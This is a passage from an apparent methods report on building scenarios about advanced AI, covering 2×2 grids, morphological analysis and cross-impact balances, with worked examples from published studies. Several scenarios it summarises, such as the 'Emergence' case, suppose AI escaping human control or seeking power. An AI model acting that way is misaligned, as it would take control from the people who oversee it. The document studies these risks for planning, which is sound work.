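The end year of a study can determine which differences between scenarios are visible. Until 2030, Korinek's business-as-usual and 20-year scenarios would look much alike, with AI automating some tasks and wages rising in both. A study that ended in 2030 could merge them. For a government reforming its pension system, that would be a serious mistake, because wages later collapse only in the 20-year scenario.

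The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) also uses 2030 as the end year for scenarios that any government department can apply to its own policies. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) have five parameters: capability, access to AI systems, safety, how much people use AI, and global cooperation. The update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), scores each parameter from 1 to 5, and the end year sets the range. A score of 1 for capability means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, because GO-Science considers it implausible that AI will be any weaker than that in 2030. For two of its five scenarios, the update adds that large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040. GO-Science includes robotics under capability, but a study that ran to 2040 would have more reason to make it a separate parameter.

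The update also has a sixth parameter. After reviewers pointed out problems with the first edition's parameters, GO-Science separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. It could then describe one future in which AI is widely used and mostly helps workers, and another with similar capabilities in which AI mostly replaces them.

A broad study has to include as parameters some things that a narrower one would calculate or ignore. Korinek wants to find out how AGI affects workers, so his model calculates wages from the arrival of AGI and would not need job losses as a parameter. GO-Science can't treat job losses purely as a result, because a defence department may want to take them as given while an employment department tries to reduce them.

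| Study | User | Outcome of concern | End year | Parameters | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | Economic policymakers | Output, wages and shared prosperity | None; AGI in 5 or 20 years | Arrival of AGI | 3 |
| Anthropic | The company itself | Safe advanced AI | None | Difficulty of making AI safe | 3 |
| Hua and Belfield | Competition regulators and lawyers | Whether EU competition law still works | None | Key inputs; speed; capability; number of actors; their nature and relationship | 486 configurations, not developed as scenarios |
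| ARL/CNI | Research libraries | AI's full potential in research and knowledge | 2035 | Foresight in design; adaptation by society; 17 further uncertainties | 4 |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Security officials | National and global security | 2030 | Capabilities gain; controllability; number of actors | 5 of 30 |
| GO-Science, 2026 | All UK government departments | Varies by department | 2030 | Capability; access; security; adoption; job displacement; global cooperation | 5 |

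### Levers and givens

Whether the number of leading AI developers is a lever or a given depends on whether the study's users can change it, as with the ease of copying a breakthrough. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, governments can reduce the number by nationalising AI companies or forcing them to merge, and increase it through competition policy. The US government could do any of these things to the leading American companies, but the Canadian government can't. EU competition regulators have some influence because they can block some mergers, but they can't create new competitors at will.

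Treating a lever as a given can lead to bad advice. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to block a merger of two AI developers. The market will end up with either one leading developer, which scores 2, or several, which scores 8. Blocking the merger lowers the score by 1 point in either case, because of legal fees and lost efficiency. A study with two scenarios, "one leader" and "several leaders", would recommend allowing the merger, because allowing it scores 1 point higher in both.

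The trouble is that blocking the merger also changes which scenario is likely. Say it reduces the chance of a single leader from 60% to 20%. The average scores are then:

- Allow: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4
- Block: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 5.8

Blocking the merger is better by 1.4 points, even though it does worse in each scenario. Comparing the options scenario by scenario misses the main reason to block it.

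The regulator can fix this by choosing a different parameter, one that it really has to take as given. Here that is how the market would respond to its decision. If blocking the merger never causes a monopoly that would otherwise not have happened, there are three possibilities:

| | One leader either way (20%) | Several leaders only if it blocks (40%) | Several leaders either way (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
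| Allow | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Block | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The averages are still 4.4 and 5.8, but the scenarios now show that blocking is worthwhile only in the middle one. The regulator should therefore try to find out how likely that scenario is.

GO-Science's simpler solution is to leave new UK policies out of all its scenarios, so that a department can add a policy and see what changes. The climate pathways take much the same approach. This makes the scenarios somewhat less realistic, since even GO-Science thinks it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The method also works less well for things the UK influences but doesn't control. For example, global cooperation remains a parameter, although British diplomacy may affect it a little. GO-Science also says that public trust could be one of the main influences on adoption, particularly if distrust leads to major government intervention,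 which its scenarios exclude.

The library study is less careful to separate uncertainties from its users' decisions. One of its 17 uncertainties is the role of libraries, which its users are also trying to decide. In one scenario, the most advanced libraries run almost entirely on an AI platform, and a group of library directors could read this as a prediction about their own choices. The scenario is more useful to a single library, which has little control over what the others do.

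The same distinction can apply to a single value of a parameter. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's study, AI progress could plateau because researchers run into technical obstacles or because governments agree to stop. They note that a plateau by agreement would be hard to maintain but less precarious, since a sudden breakthrough couldn't end it so easily. An official deciding whether to support such an agreement needs to treat the technical obstacles as a parameter and the agreement as an option.

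Anthropic's case is harder to classify because one company can't set the pace of AI progress, but a company that trains leading models contributes to it. Anthropic mostly treats rapid progress as something to prepare for. It also acknowledges that building the most advanced models, which it thinks safety research needs, could accelerate a dangerous technology. In 2023 it planned to promise not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. This makes its own pace an option, and the results of that option depend heavily on the scenario. Training ever larger models is fairly harmless if making AI safe is easy, but may be disastrous if it is impossible.

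### What a narrow scope can hide

A study can choose the right parameters for its scope and still mislead its user if the scope leaves out something important. Hua and Belfield conclude that EU competition law will remain effective in many scenarios, but they also say it could either help or hinder the other aims of AI governance. If alignment is difficult and a race among several companies is more dangerous than a single cautious leader, effective enforcement might make a catastrophe more likely. But if a single leader would become a tyrant, as in one of the Canadian scenarios, effective enforcement might be one of the best protections available. Hua and Belfield's variables don't distinguish these cases because they measure only whether the law is effective, not whether enforcing it does good.

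Korinek's advice on sharing the gains from AGI similarly assumes that people remain in control of it. He could defend this assumption by arguing that finance ministries can't make AI safe, and that no tax system will do better than another if AI escapes human control. The difficulty of alignment would then be as irrelevant to the ministry's choice as it was to the invented regulator's. But it would matter if the ministry also decided how much to spend on safety research.

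The Canadian study doesn't include adoption as a parameter, even though it falls within the study's scope. Two of the six main risks that Cass-Beggs and da Mota list are about adoption: a country that adopts AI too slowly may decline, and one that adopts it too extensively may gradually hand over its decisions to machines. They assume that people will use AI more if it is more controllable. GO-Science, which does vary adoption, generally assumes that it rises with capability, but warns that laws, culture or limited access could keep it low even if AI is very capable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do list adoption among the variables they left out, and they invite readers to try different values. A list of omitted variables takes little effort to write, and a narrow study is hard to trust without one.

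A wider scope, though, leaves less room for detail on each subject. GO-Science's scenarios cover nearly every area of policy, so GO-Science asks departments to work out the details and suggests topics to look into further, such as job quality, loneliness and inequality. Hua and Belfield's narrower scope gave them room to explain why a regulator would find it easier to redistribute computing power than talent.

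The six studies only weakly support Convergence Analysis's expectation that larger scopes need more parameters. The broadest, GO-Science's, has six parameters, but Hua and Belfield have five for a single area of law, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota have three for the whole of national security. The libraries have 19 if we count the further uncertainties. The support is weak partly because these researchers use their parameters differently. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine theirs, so each new parameter at least doubles the number of configurations. Hua and Belfield analyze theirs one at a time, so a sixth would have added only one more analysis. A researcher who wants to combine parameters across a broad scope will soon have too many configurations to go through by hand and will need another method.

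## How many parameters can be reasoned through by hand?

Most scenario planners never have to deal with too many configurations, because the usual method uses only two parameters with two values each. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) point out in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that this approach is so common that researchers have called it the standard one.

### The two-axis method

Published instructions differ in detail. Wright and Cairns's version has eight stages, which Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-factorial scenarios*, quote in full. UNDP, the United Nations Development Programme, has a shorter guide for teams that plan development work. Together they give roughly this procedure:

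1. Set the question. The team agrees on the issue and how many years ahead to look.
2. List the driving forces. Members write down whatever might shape the answer, first alone and then together, and group related forces into clusters.
3. Describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by impact and uncertainty. UNDP suggests scoring impact and certainty from 1 to 5.
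5. Take the two that combine the highest impact with the lowest certainty, and make them the axes of a grid.
6. Write a story for each of the four corners.

In UNDP's example, the axes are the pace of technological adoption and the level of social cohesion. Fast adoption produces an inclusive digital society if cohesion is high, and a split between tech elites and marginalised communities if it is low. Slow adoption produces a stagnant society, either united or divided. Forces that aren't axes can still appear in the stories. Climate migration, for instance, might strain cities in all four scenarios.

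Most of the selection happens in the ranking in step 4, which can easily go wrong. UNDP measures impact by how many people, sectors or regions a force affects and how profoundly it changes them, which isn't the same as how much the force matters to the decision. In the example of the invented regulator, the difficulty of alignment would rank first for impact, yet it made no difference to the regulator's choice. The team should instead score each force by how much it changes the ranking of the team's options.

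The certainty scores have a different weakness, because UNDP judges certainty partly by how much the team agrees. If everyone on the team expects AGI within five years, they will score its arrival date as nearly certain and leave it out. Two skeptics on the team would be enough to make the date an axis. UNDP tells teams to look at the data and beware of overconfidence, but a team that already agrees has little reason to think the warning applies to it.

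### Clear poles and independent axes

Importance and uncertainty aren't enough. Each axis also needs two clear poles, and neither axis should largely determine the other.

Clear poles are harder to write than they look. UNDP asks for specific extremes, and its example for AI is "Rapid, equitable adoption" and "Slow, uneven adoption". These poles combine speed with fairness, so the axis leaves out fast but uneven adoption, which is one of the likelier outcomes. The team could make speed the axis and let fairness vary in the stories, or use fairness as the second axis.

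Roth and colleagues find the same fault in a published grid about digital technology. One of its axes runs from laissez-faire public policy to a state that actively builds new systems, and the other runs from one style of management to another. Since an economy could have both styles of management or neither, they treat each end of both axes as a separate yes-or-no parameter. That gives 2⁴ = 16 scenarios, of which the original grid contains four. In one of the missing 12, none of the four factors matters much. Roth and colleagues call this a null scenario and recommend including it as a reminder that the planners may have picked the wrong factors. Some of the 12 are strained, such as an economy with both laissez-faire policy and an entrepreneurial state, but it is still better to consider such combinations before rejecting them than to use a grid that leaves them out.

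Wright and Cairns test whether two factors are independent by checking that all four corners are plausible. If one isn't, the team should merge the two factors and bring in the next factor on the list. The start and end years of the transition to very advanced AI fail this test, since the transition can't end before it begins.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because four plausible corners can still differ greatly in probability. For example, if short timelines usually go with fast takeoff and long timelines with slow takeoff, those two corners might have a probability of 45% each and the two mixed corners 5% each. A team that gives all four equal attention would then spend half its time on futures with a combined probability of 10%. That may still be worthwhile if the unlikely corners are the most dangerous, but the team should make that choice knowingly.

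UNDP advises treating a force's influence on other forces as a sign of high impact. This makes dependent axes more likely, because the two highest-ranked forces have a good chance of influencing each other.

### An axis that is also the answer

A 2023 study by Koebe, Schillings and Schwarz shows a different problem with choosing axes. They asked how superintelligence might affect the health of the world's population. Their first axis is whether superintelligence dominates people or people stay in charge. Their second is whether its effect on health is positive or negative, which is the question they set out to study.

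| | Health improves | Health gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence dominates | It monitors people and steers them towards healthy habits, at the cost of their autonomy | It maximises the profits of companies and accepts the harm to everyone else |
| People stay in charge | They use it to improve their own health | They use it to manipulate each other, for example with disinformation about vaccines |

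The main objection to scenarios defined by health outcomes is that planners can't use them to find out which policies protect health. If a scenario is defined as one where health gets worse, health gets worse in it whatever policy a planner tests. A policy that prevented the harm would move the world into a different scenario.

The purpose that superintelligence serves would be a more useful second axis. In the top row, superintelligence is dominant in both scenarios, and it already promotes health in one and profit in the other. In the bottom row, people use it for their health or to gain power over others. The four stories would hardly change with this axis, but a planner would have to work out the effect on health instead of assuming it. They could then ask whether a supervisory body would limit the damage done by a profit-maximising system. They might also find exceptions, such as a company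 that profits from keeping its customers well.

The original choice has the advantage of guaranteeing that the study covers both good and bad outcomes. The designers of the shared climate pathways also started from outcomes, but they then looked for the forces behind them. Koebe and colleagues adapted an earlier set of scenarios instead of explicitly identifying the driving forces. They describe the work as exploratory and acknowledge that the division into positive and negative effects is their own assumption. Their grid is reasonable as a catalogue of things to hope for and guard against. Each scenario comes with policy suggestions, but the grid can't show that those policies would work.

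### Why parameters need to be combined

Combining two well-chosen parameters in a grid has a big advantage over listing the values of each separately, because the effect of one parameter can depend on the value of the other. Katzke illustrates this for Convergence Analysis by combining two single-parameter studies. The columns are Korinek's three arrival dates for AGI and the rows are Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, giving nine scenarios.

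If they considered each parameter separately, most people worried about AI would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But they shouldn't necessarily prefer the later date in every scenario, because if alignment is easy, AGI may do more good than harm, and having it sooner may be better. Katzke stresses that this argument is hypothetical and that he isn't recommending haste.

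Some invented scores make the effect easier to see:

| | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy | 10 | 6 |
| Alignment hard | −20 | −4 |

If the two rows are equally likely, AGI in five years averages −5 and AGI in 20 years averages 1. A study that rated the parameters one at a time would conclude that later is better, which is wrong in the top row. The size of the interaction is the effect of an early arrival when alignment is easy minus its effect when alignment is hard:

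*I* = (10 − 6) − (−20 − (−4)) = 4 − (−16) = 20

When *I* is zero, timing has the same effect in both rows, and rating the parameters separately loses no information. An interaction doesn't always change the decision. For example, if AGI in 20 years scored 12 in the top row, *I* would still be 14, but the later date would be better whatever the difficulty.

Suppose a government could delay AGI by 15 years. The table also shows how confident it would have to be that alignment is easy before it refused. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is easy. Delay loses 4 points if alignment is easy and gains 16 if it is hard, so it is worthwhile if 4*p* < 16(1 − *p*), which means *p* < 0.8. Two separate ratings could not yield this threshold. Hua and Belfield's assessment of competition law took each variable separately, so it would have missed any effect of this kind.

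### Three strategies on one grid

A 2024 analysis of AI governance fills in a grid of almost the same shape, with three strategies to choose from:

- Cooperative development: national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, so that several of them can build aligned AI and use it to defend against dangerous AI.
- Strategic advantage: the United States or a group of allies nationalises its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to develop aligned transformative AI first.
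- Global moratorium: countries agree to slow or stop development above a certain level of capability, for example by limiting the computing power used for training, to gain time for safety research.

The analysis measures alignment difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, existing techniques are enough. At levels 4 to 7, techniques that are still experimental would work. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. Simplified to nine cells, the conclusions are:

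| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | A stronger form of cooperative development, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

In the left column, where timelines are short, the advice changes from winning a race to stopping it as alignment gets harder. If alignment is easy, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, and a single strong project might contain both. If alignment is close to impossible, it doesn't matter who wins, because nobody can control the result. So a study can't recommend a response to short timelines without specifying how hard alignment is. In the right column, where timelines are long, the difficulty doesn't change the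 advice, because research has time to catch up and a moratorium would be premature.

The nine cells leave out some exceptions. For example, if transformative AI arrived as early as 2027, a moratorium would become attractive even if alignment were easy, because society would have almost no time to prepare for misuse.

The grid also assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. The second assumption is unrealistic, a limitation noted in the analysis. Someone who thinks a race would probably lead to war should be slower to choose strategic advantage than the grid suggests. A moratorium is also the hardest of the three to bring about, so a cell marked "moratorium" doesn't justify a campaigner working on nothing else.

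The grid has no separate axes for two further parameters, takeoff speed and the balance between offence and defence. The analysis links them to the existing parameters instead, since long timelines tend to go with slow takeoff, and hard alignment with technology that favours attackers. Including all four parameters, with three values each, would have produced 81 cells. Leaving two out keeps the grid readable, but no separate cell covers a world in which alignment is easy and attackers still have a large advantage. Cooperative development would struggle in that world because it relies on defences being ready in time.

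A more general limitation is that each cell gives the best strategy for someone who knows which cell they are in. Since nobody knows this, it matters how easily countries can switch strategies. Countries that start with cooperative development can tighten the rules into a moratorium or move to a race. A race is much harder to stop because it destroys the trust that the alternatives need. The analysis therefore treats cooperative development as the default under uncertainty, where circumstances allow it. That advice comes from comparing the cells with each other, which is easy with only nine cells.

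### Where the limit comes from

Katzke puts the upper limit for this kind of reasoning at around four to six parameters, depending on how many values each one has. He doesn't derive the figure, but the arithmetic makes it plausible:

| Parameters | 2 values each | 3 values each | 4 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 1,024 |
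| 6 | 64 | 729 | 4,096 |

Six parameters with two values each give 64 configurations, and four parameters with three values each give 81, so both ends of Katzke's range correspond to somewhat under 100 configurations. If a team can handle at most *M* configurations and every parameter has *n* values, it can combine at most log *M* / log *n* parameters, rounded down. For *M* = 100, that is six parameters with two values, four with three values, three with four values, or two with five values.

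A rough estimate of the work supports the same conclusion. Suppose a team wants to judge three strategies in every configuration and spends ten minutes on each judgement. Four three-value parameters require 243 judgements, which take about 40 hours, or one working week. Six such parameters require 2,187 judgements and about nine weeks, by which time the team will probably have forgotten the standards it applied in the first week.

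A team may have time to work through more parameters than it can understand together. Two parameters form one pair that could interact, while six form 15, not counting interactions among three or more. A team could fill in all 64 cells for six two-value parameters and still be unable to explain why the advice changes where it does.

Adding a value can create as much work as adding a parameter. Four two-value parameters give 16 configurations. Adding a middle value to each raises this to 81, whereas adding two more two-value parameters would raise it only to 64. A middle value is worth adding if the best option there differs from the best option at both ends. In the 2024 analysis, medium timelines only partly meet this standard, because the advice for them matches the advice for long timelines when alignment is easy and the advice for short timelines when it is very hard. With more configurations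 than this, researchers need a way to discard or group them without considering each one.

### Are two axes too few?

People can manage four parameters or more, so stopping at two needs some justification. Roth and colleagues think most people could work through a table of eight or 16 scenarios without a computer. They object that the standard procedure collects a long list of factors but has no systematic way to use a third. In Wright and Cairns's version, factor C is used only as a substitute if A and B turn out to be dependent.

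Other critics doubt that the method is as simple as it looks. Two researchers spent two years following professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research as they built and used scenario axes. The axes are meant to help people with different views of the future work within one structure, but the researchers found three different ideas of what the axes were for. They could serve as a backbone, a building scaffold or a foundation. Someone who sees them as a scaffold can remove them once the scenarios are built, while someone who sees them as a foundation has to keep them. Colleagues who disagree about this may also disagree about whether a good story can leave its corner of the grid.

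Ramirez and Wilkinson likewise find that planners interpret the 2×2 method in very different ways, even within one school of scenario planning. They contrast two interpretations, which they call grid and frames, and describe the advantages and drawbacks of each. They want planners to choose an interpretation deliberately and stop treating the method as easy, not to abandon it.

The argument for using two axes is mainly that they make the results easier to use. An official can draw four scenarios from memory in a meeting and ask how a proposal would do in each, which nobody can do with 81. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed and flexibility among the method's hallmarks, and reports that planners often use it to test medium- and long-term policies because it ensures that they are robust in a range of environments. "Ensures" is too strong, because a policy that does well in all four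 scenarios has been tested against only two uncertainties, and a third could still make it fail. For example, cooperative development looks safe throughout the right-hand column of the 2024 grid, but it could fail if the major powers won't negotiate in good faith.

Roth and colleagues accept that two axes are enough in many cases, provided that each axis's poles are mutually exclusive and cover all the possibilities. They recommend their larger tables when a 2×2 grid seems to oversimplify the future. A team can also analyze more parameters than it presents. For example, it could work through all 16 combinations of four two-value parameters, find the two parameters that most often change the advice, and show its users the four scenarios those two produce, marking any scenario where one of the other parameters would reverse the advice.

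## What changes when many parameters are combined at once?

Teams with too many configurations to review by hand usually turn to morphological analysis, which the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky began developing in the 1930s. According to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis*, Zwicky applied it to the classification of astronomical objects, jet and rocket engines, and the law of space travel.

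Zwicky and his successor Rhyne did the work by hand, and Rhyne's variant allows only six or seven parameters, according to *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (2017). Software removed most of that limit in the mid-1990s. Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society has used the method on problems from bomb shelters to school assessment, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has used it for AI scenarios.

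### Checking pairs instead of configurations

The analyst draws a grid with one column for each parameter and lists that parameter's values in the column. The analyst then compares the values two at a time and marks the pairs that can't occur together. Any configuration that contains a marked pair is also impossible, so software can delete all such configurations at once.

This works because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of configurations. For *k* parameters with *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ values, the number of configurations is the product *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ, as before. The number of pairs of values from different parameters is

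*P* = Σ *n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ, summed over all *i* < *j*

If every parameter has *n* values, these become *N* = *n*ᵏ and *P* = ½*k*(*k* − 1)*n*². With four values each:

| Parameters | Pairs to judge | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 256 |
| 6 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 448 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 720 | 1,048,576 |

A team that spends two minutes on each judgment could assess the 720 pairs in the bottom row in three working days, but would need about 17 working years to assess the million configurations.

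Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used the method to imagine Earth in a thousand years and suggest what signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets. Their technology grid had five parameters with 5, 4, 2, 3 and 3 values, which gives 360 configurations but only 113 pairs of values. They rejected 50 pairs, which left 11 configurations. Rejecting fewer than half of the pairs removed 97% of the configurations because each configuration contains ten pairs and a single rejected pair eliminates it.

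The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, draft arguments for and against each pair. This saved a lot of time, but some of Claude's assessments were wrong, so the researchers reviewed them all and made the final decisions themselves.

The result also depends on how strict the consistency check is. Haqq-Misra and colleagues scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They kept pairs that scored 2 or 3 in a separate grid of political, economic and social parameters, but only pairs that scored 3 in the technology grid. They had pointed out that a smaller set would be easier to analyse, which is a good practical reason to be strict but doesn't make pairs that scored 2 impossible.

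### How to judge a pair

In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) recommends that an outside facilitator take a group of experts through the grid, one pair of parameters at a time. The facilitator first asks whether the two parameters directly constrain each other. If they do, the group marks each pair of their values as a good fit, possible but doubtful, or impossible; otherwise it skips them all. The group also writes down its reasons, since people will later ask why it excluded one future and kept another.

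Two parameter values can be incompatible for logical or empirical reasons. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, a policy of building only in the largest cities logically contradicted a policy of giving everyone shelters of the same quality. The conflict is empirical when a disaster plan combines earthquakes with a strategy of prevention, because nobody can yet prevent an earthquake.

Ritchey also allows combinations to be ruled out for normative reasons. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, rejected a combination in which rescue services had specialised equipment without the training to use it, although it was possible. This makes sense for a grid of options to choose from, but it is dangerous when the aim is to prepare for possible futures. A team that crossed out "arms race" with "weak international rules" because nobody should want that combination would delete one of the futures that most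 need a plan.

The check has a blind spot, because three values can be compatible in pairs but impossible together. Suppose AGI becomes feasible in five years, solving alignment takes ten, and developers refuse to build AGI until they have solved it. A study of when AGI gets built might include the following three values:

- AGI exists in five years.
- Solving alignment takes ten years.
- Nobody builds AGI before alignment is solved.

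Suppose a configuration says that AGI will exist in five years, that alignment will take ten, and that developers will wait for alignment before building AGI. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't, so a pairwise check would keep the configuration. For example, AGI can exist in five years while alignment takes ten if developers don't wait, and they can wait and still have AGI in five years if alignment takes no longer than that. The team can catch such cases by reading a sample of the configurations that pass the check, or avoid this one by using a single parameter for whether alignment is solved before AGI arrives.

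Even a thorough check may leave too many configurations to read. Ritchey finds that 1% to 10% usually survive, but that long-term scenario studies often keep many more because it is hard to rule out anything about the distant future. If a study starts with 15 million configurations, 1% is still 150,000.

The team can explore a set of this size without reading every combination. They fix one or two values, such as "AGI within five years", and the software shows which values of the other parameters are still possible. To write a handful of scenarios, though, the team has to group the remaining combinations or choose among them.

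### What the method requires of parameters

In the simplest grids, the values of each parameter are mutually exclusive, so a configuration with one value per column describes a single state of the world. "Private companies lead" and "American developers lead" would be bad values for one parameter because both can be true at once. The team should split them into two parameters, one for the type of developer and one for the country. Ritchey's later overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), allows several values in a column to apply at once, provided that the team defines the column that way and handles the logic accordingly.

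The values must also be exhaustive, or the grid will omit some futures before anyone has judged them. Ritchey suggests adding a value such as "none of the above" to any column that has nothing compatible with some value in another column. For example, "which country leads the race" needs a value for worlds with no race.

Finally, people have to be able to judge the pairs. Nobody can say whether "fast takeoff" is compatible with "society adapts" until the team has defined both. Ritchey calls the check a "garbage detector" because it exposes vague concepts quickly. It also shows whether the team has chosen a suitable number of values. The team can merge two neighbouring values if they get the same verdict in every comparison, and should split a value if the group keeps answering "it depends which kind".

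The parameters of a morphological grid don't have to be independent, unlike the axes of a 2×2 grid. If the parameters were completely independent, the check for incompatible pairs would find none and remove nothing.

### Cross-impact balances

Two values can be compatible even if each makes the other unlikely. Analysts can account for this with cross-impact balances, a method of scoring how strongly each value promotes or hinders every other. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, describe the usual set-up as 10 to 20 parameters with two to four values each, and scores from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

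Each score measures the effect of one value on another in one direction. Rivalry between countries may speed up AI progress more than fast progress increases rivalry, so the analyst needs two scores for each pair of values, whereas a morphological check needs one verdict. Both methods work from pairs of values, but this one adds up their effects across a whole configuration.

Let *z* be a configuration and *z*ᵢ its value for parameter *i*. Let *C*(*z*ᵢ → *l*) be the score for the effect of *z*ᵢ on a value *l* of another parameter *j*. The total support for *l* is

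*θ*ⱼ(*l*) = Σ *C*(*z*ᵢ → *l*), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

The configuration is consistent if, for every parameter, the value it contains has at least as much support as any alternative.

This invented example has three parameters: AI progress is fast or slow, the leading countries are rivals or cooperate, and safety rules are loose or strict. Each row gives the effects of one value. The effect on the other value of a parameter (slow progress, cooperation or strict rules) has the opposite sign.

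| Effect of… | on fast progress | on rivalry | on loose rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | 0 |
| Rivalry | +2 | – | +2 |
| Cooperation | −1 | – | −2 |
| Loose rules | +1 | 0 | – |
| Strict rules | −2 | −1 | – |

Fast progress with cooperation and strict rules is an inconsistent configuration, because fast progress scores −3 (−1 from cooperation and −2 from strict rules) while slow progress scores +3. Only two of the eight configurations are consistent: fast progress with rivalry and loose rules, and slow progress with cooperation and strict rules. A morphological check would probably keep all eight, since no two values in any of them exclude each other.

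This makes cross-impact balances much better at reducing a large set, but they can remove futures that matter. A government may want to bring about fast progress under cooperation and strict rules. In the example, the other forces would work against this combination, so the government would have to keep intervening. If the study deletes the configuration, nobody will work out how much intervention sustaining it would take. The method can also leave a long list of configurations. One German energy study in the review by Weimer-Jehle and colleagues kept 1,725 storylines for statistical analysis and developed four in detail.

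A program called ScenarioWizard can add up the scores and test every combination, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*. Getting the scores takes more work. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) studied Germany's energy transition with 15 parameters of three values each, which gives 3¹⁵ (about 14.3 million) configurations and requires 1,890 scores. They had a language model play five experts who argued about each score before agreeing on it and stating how confident they were. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which the scores varied at random, more widely where confidence was low.

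Having one model play five experts is cheap and easy to repeat, and anyone can read the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But the five opinions aren't independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. Ross and Ross also warn that a configuration can pass the test and still make an incoherent story.

Neither method shows how the world gets from the present to a given configuration. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) addresses this with software that searches for possible sequences of events. One test started from the relations among six countries in January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs could be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, but the software found only eight outcomes reachable within five events. Five pairs were at war in at least one of these outcomes, including all three pairs that had actually gone to war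 by January 2026. The result is encouraging, but the designers already knew about those wars when they built the model.

### An AI study with 15 million configurations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied a variant of morphological analysis to AI. The journal *Futures* published Kilian and colleagues' study in August 2023, and the details here come from their manuscript. They chose 14 parameters in three groups:

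- Technology: capability, takeoff speed, how widely AI spreads, timeline, what accelerates progress, and the technical paradigm.
- Society and risk: race dynamics, the dominant type of risk, and the main technical safety problem.
- Control: safety techniques, who develops advanced AI first, in which region, international governance, and corporate governance.

Four parameters have four values and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations. "Timeline" here means when high-level AI arrives, as in Korinek's study, although Convergence Analysis describes it as the length of the transition.

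Morphological analysis usually relies on a small group of experts in one room. Kilian and colleagues thought that AI was too contested for this and surveyed a wider range of people, including staff of AI companies, academics, risk analysts and members of online forums. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on its impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. "Impact" in practice meant harm: strong international governance scored only 15 out of 100, although it would presumably change a great deal. These are some of the average ratings:

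| Value | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI that seeks influence | 84 | 65 |
| High-level AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| High-level AI in 20 to 40 years | 59 | 66 |
| High-level AI in over 40 years | 34 | 43 |
| Goal alignment as the main technical problem | 70 | 74 |
| First developed in the US or EU | 20 | 78 |
| International cooperation | 13 | 37 |

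The likelihoods aren't probabilities. The three for the timeline add up to 151, and only one of those values can come true.

The next step was to combine the values in pairs by averaging their ratings. Human-level AI, for example, had an impact of 74 and a likelihood of 51, and a competitive takeoff had 50 and 55. The pair therefore got an impact of 62 and a likelihood of 53. Kilian and colleagues then sorted the pairs with *k*-means clustering. This algorithm starts with *k* centre points, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They used four groups and matched each value to one of them, which gave four scenarios:

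| Scenario | Arrival of advanced AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Over 40 years | Countries turn inward, AI improves slowly, and the main danger is misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | 20 to 40 years | Western technology giants gain power over states, and AI changes society faster than institutions can adapt |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 20 to 40 years | General abilities emerge unexpectedly from networks of many AI systems, whose goals are hard to align |
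| Emergence | Under 20 years | An arms race leads to a fast takeoff in a secretive project outside the West, and the AI seeks power |

Kilian and colleagues considered Emergence the least likely and most harmful of the four. Their study dates from just before the release of ChatGPT. Balancing Act depends on a capability value in which AI remains about as capable as it was in 2022. AI progress since then has ruled out that value and, with it, a quarter of the configurations.

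### How the method shaped the four scenarios

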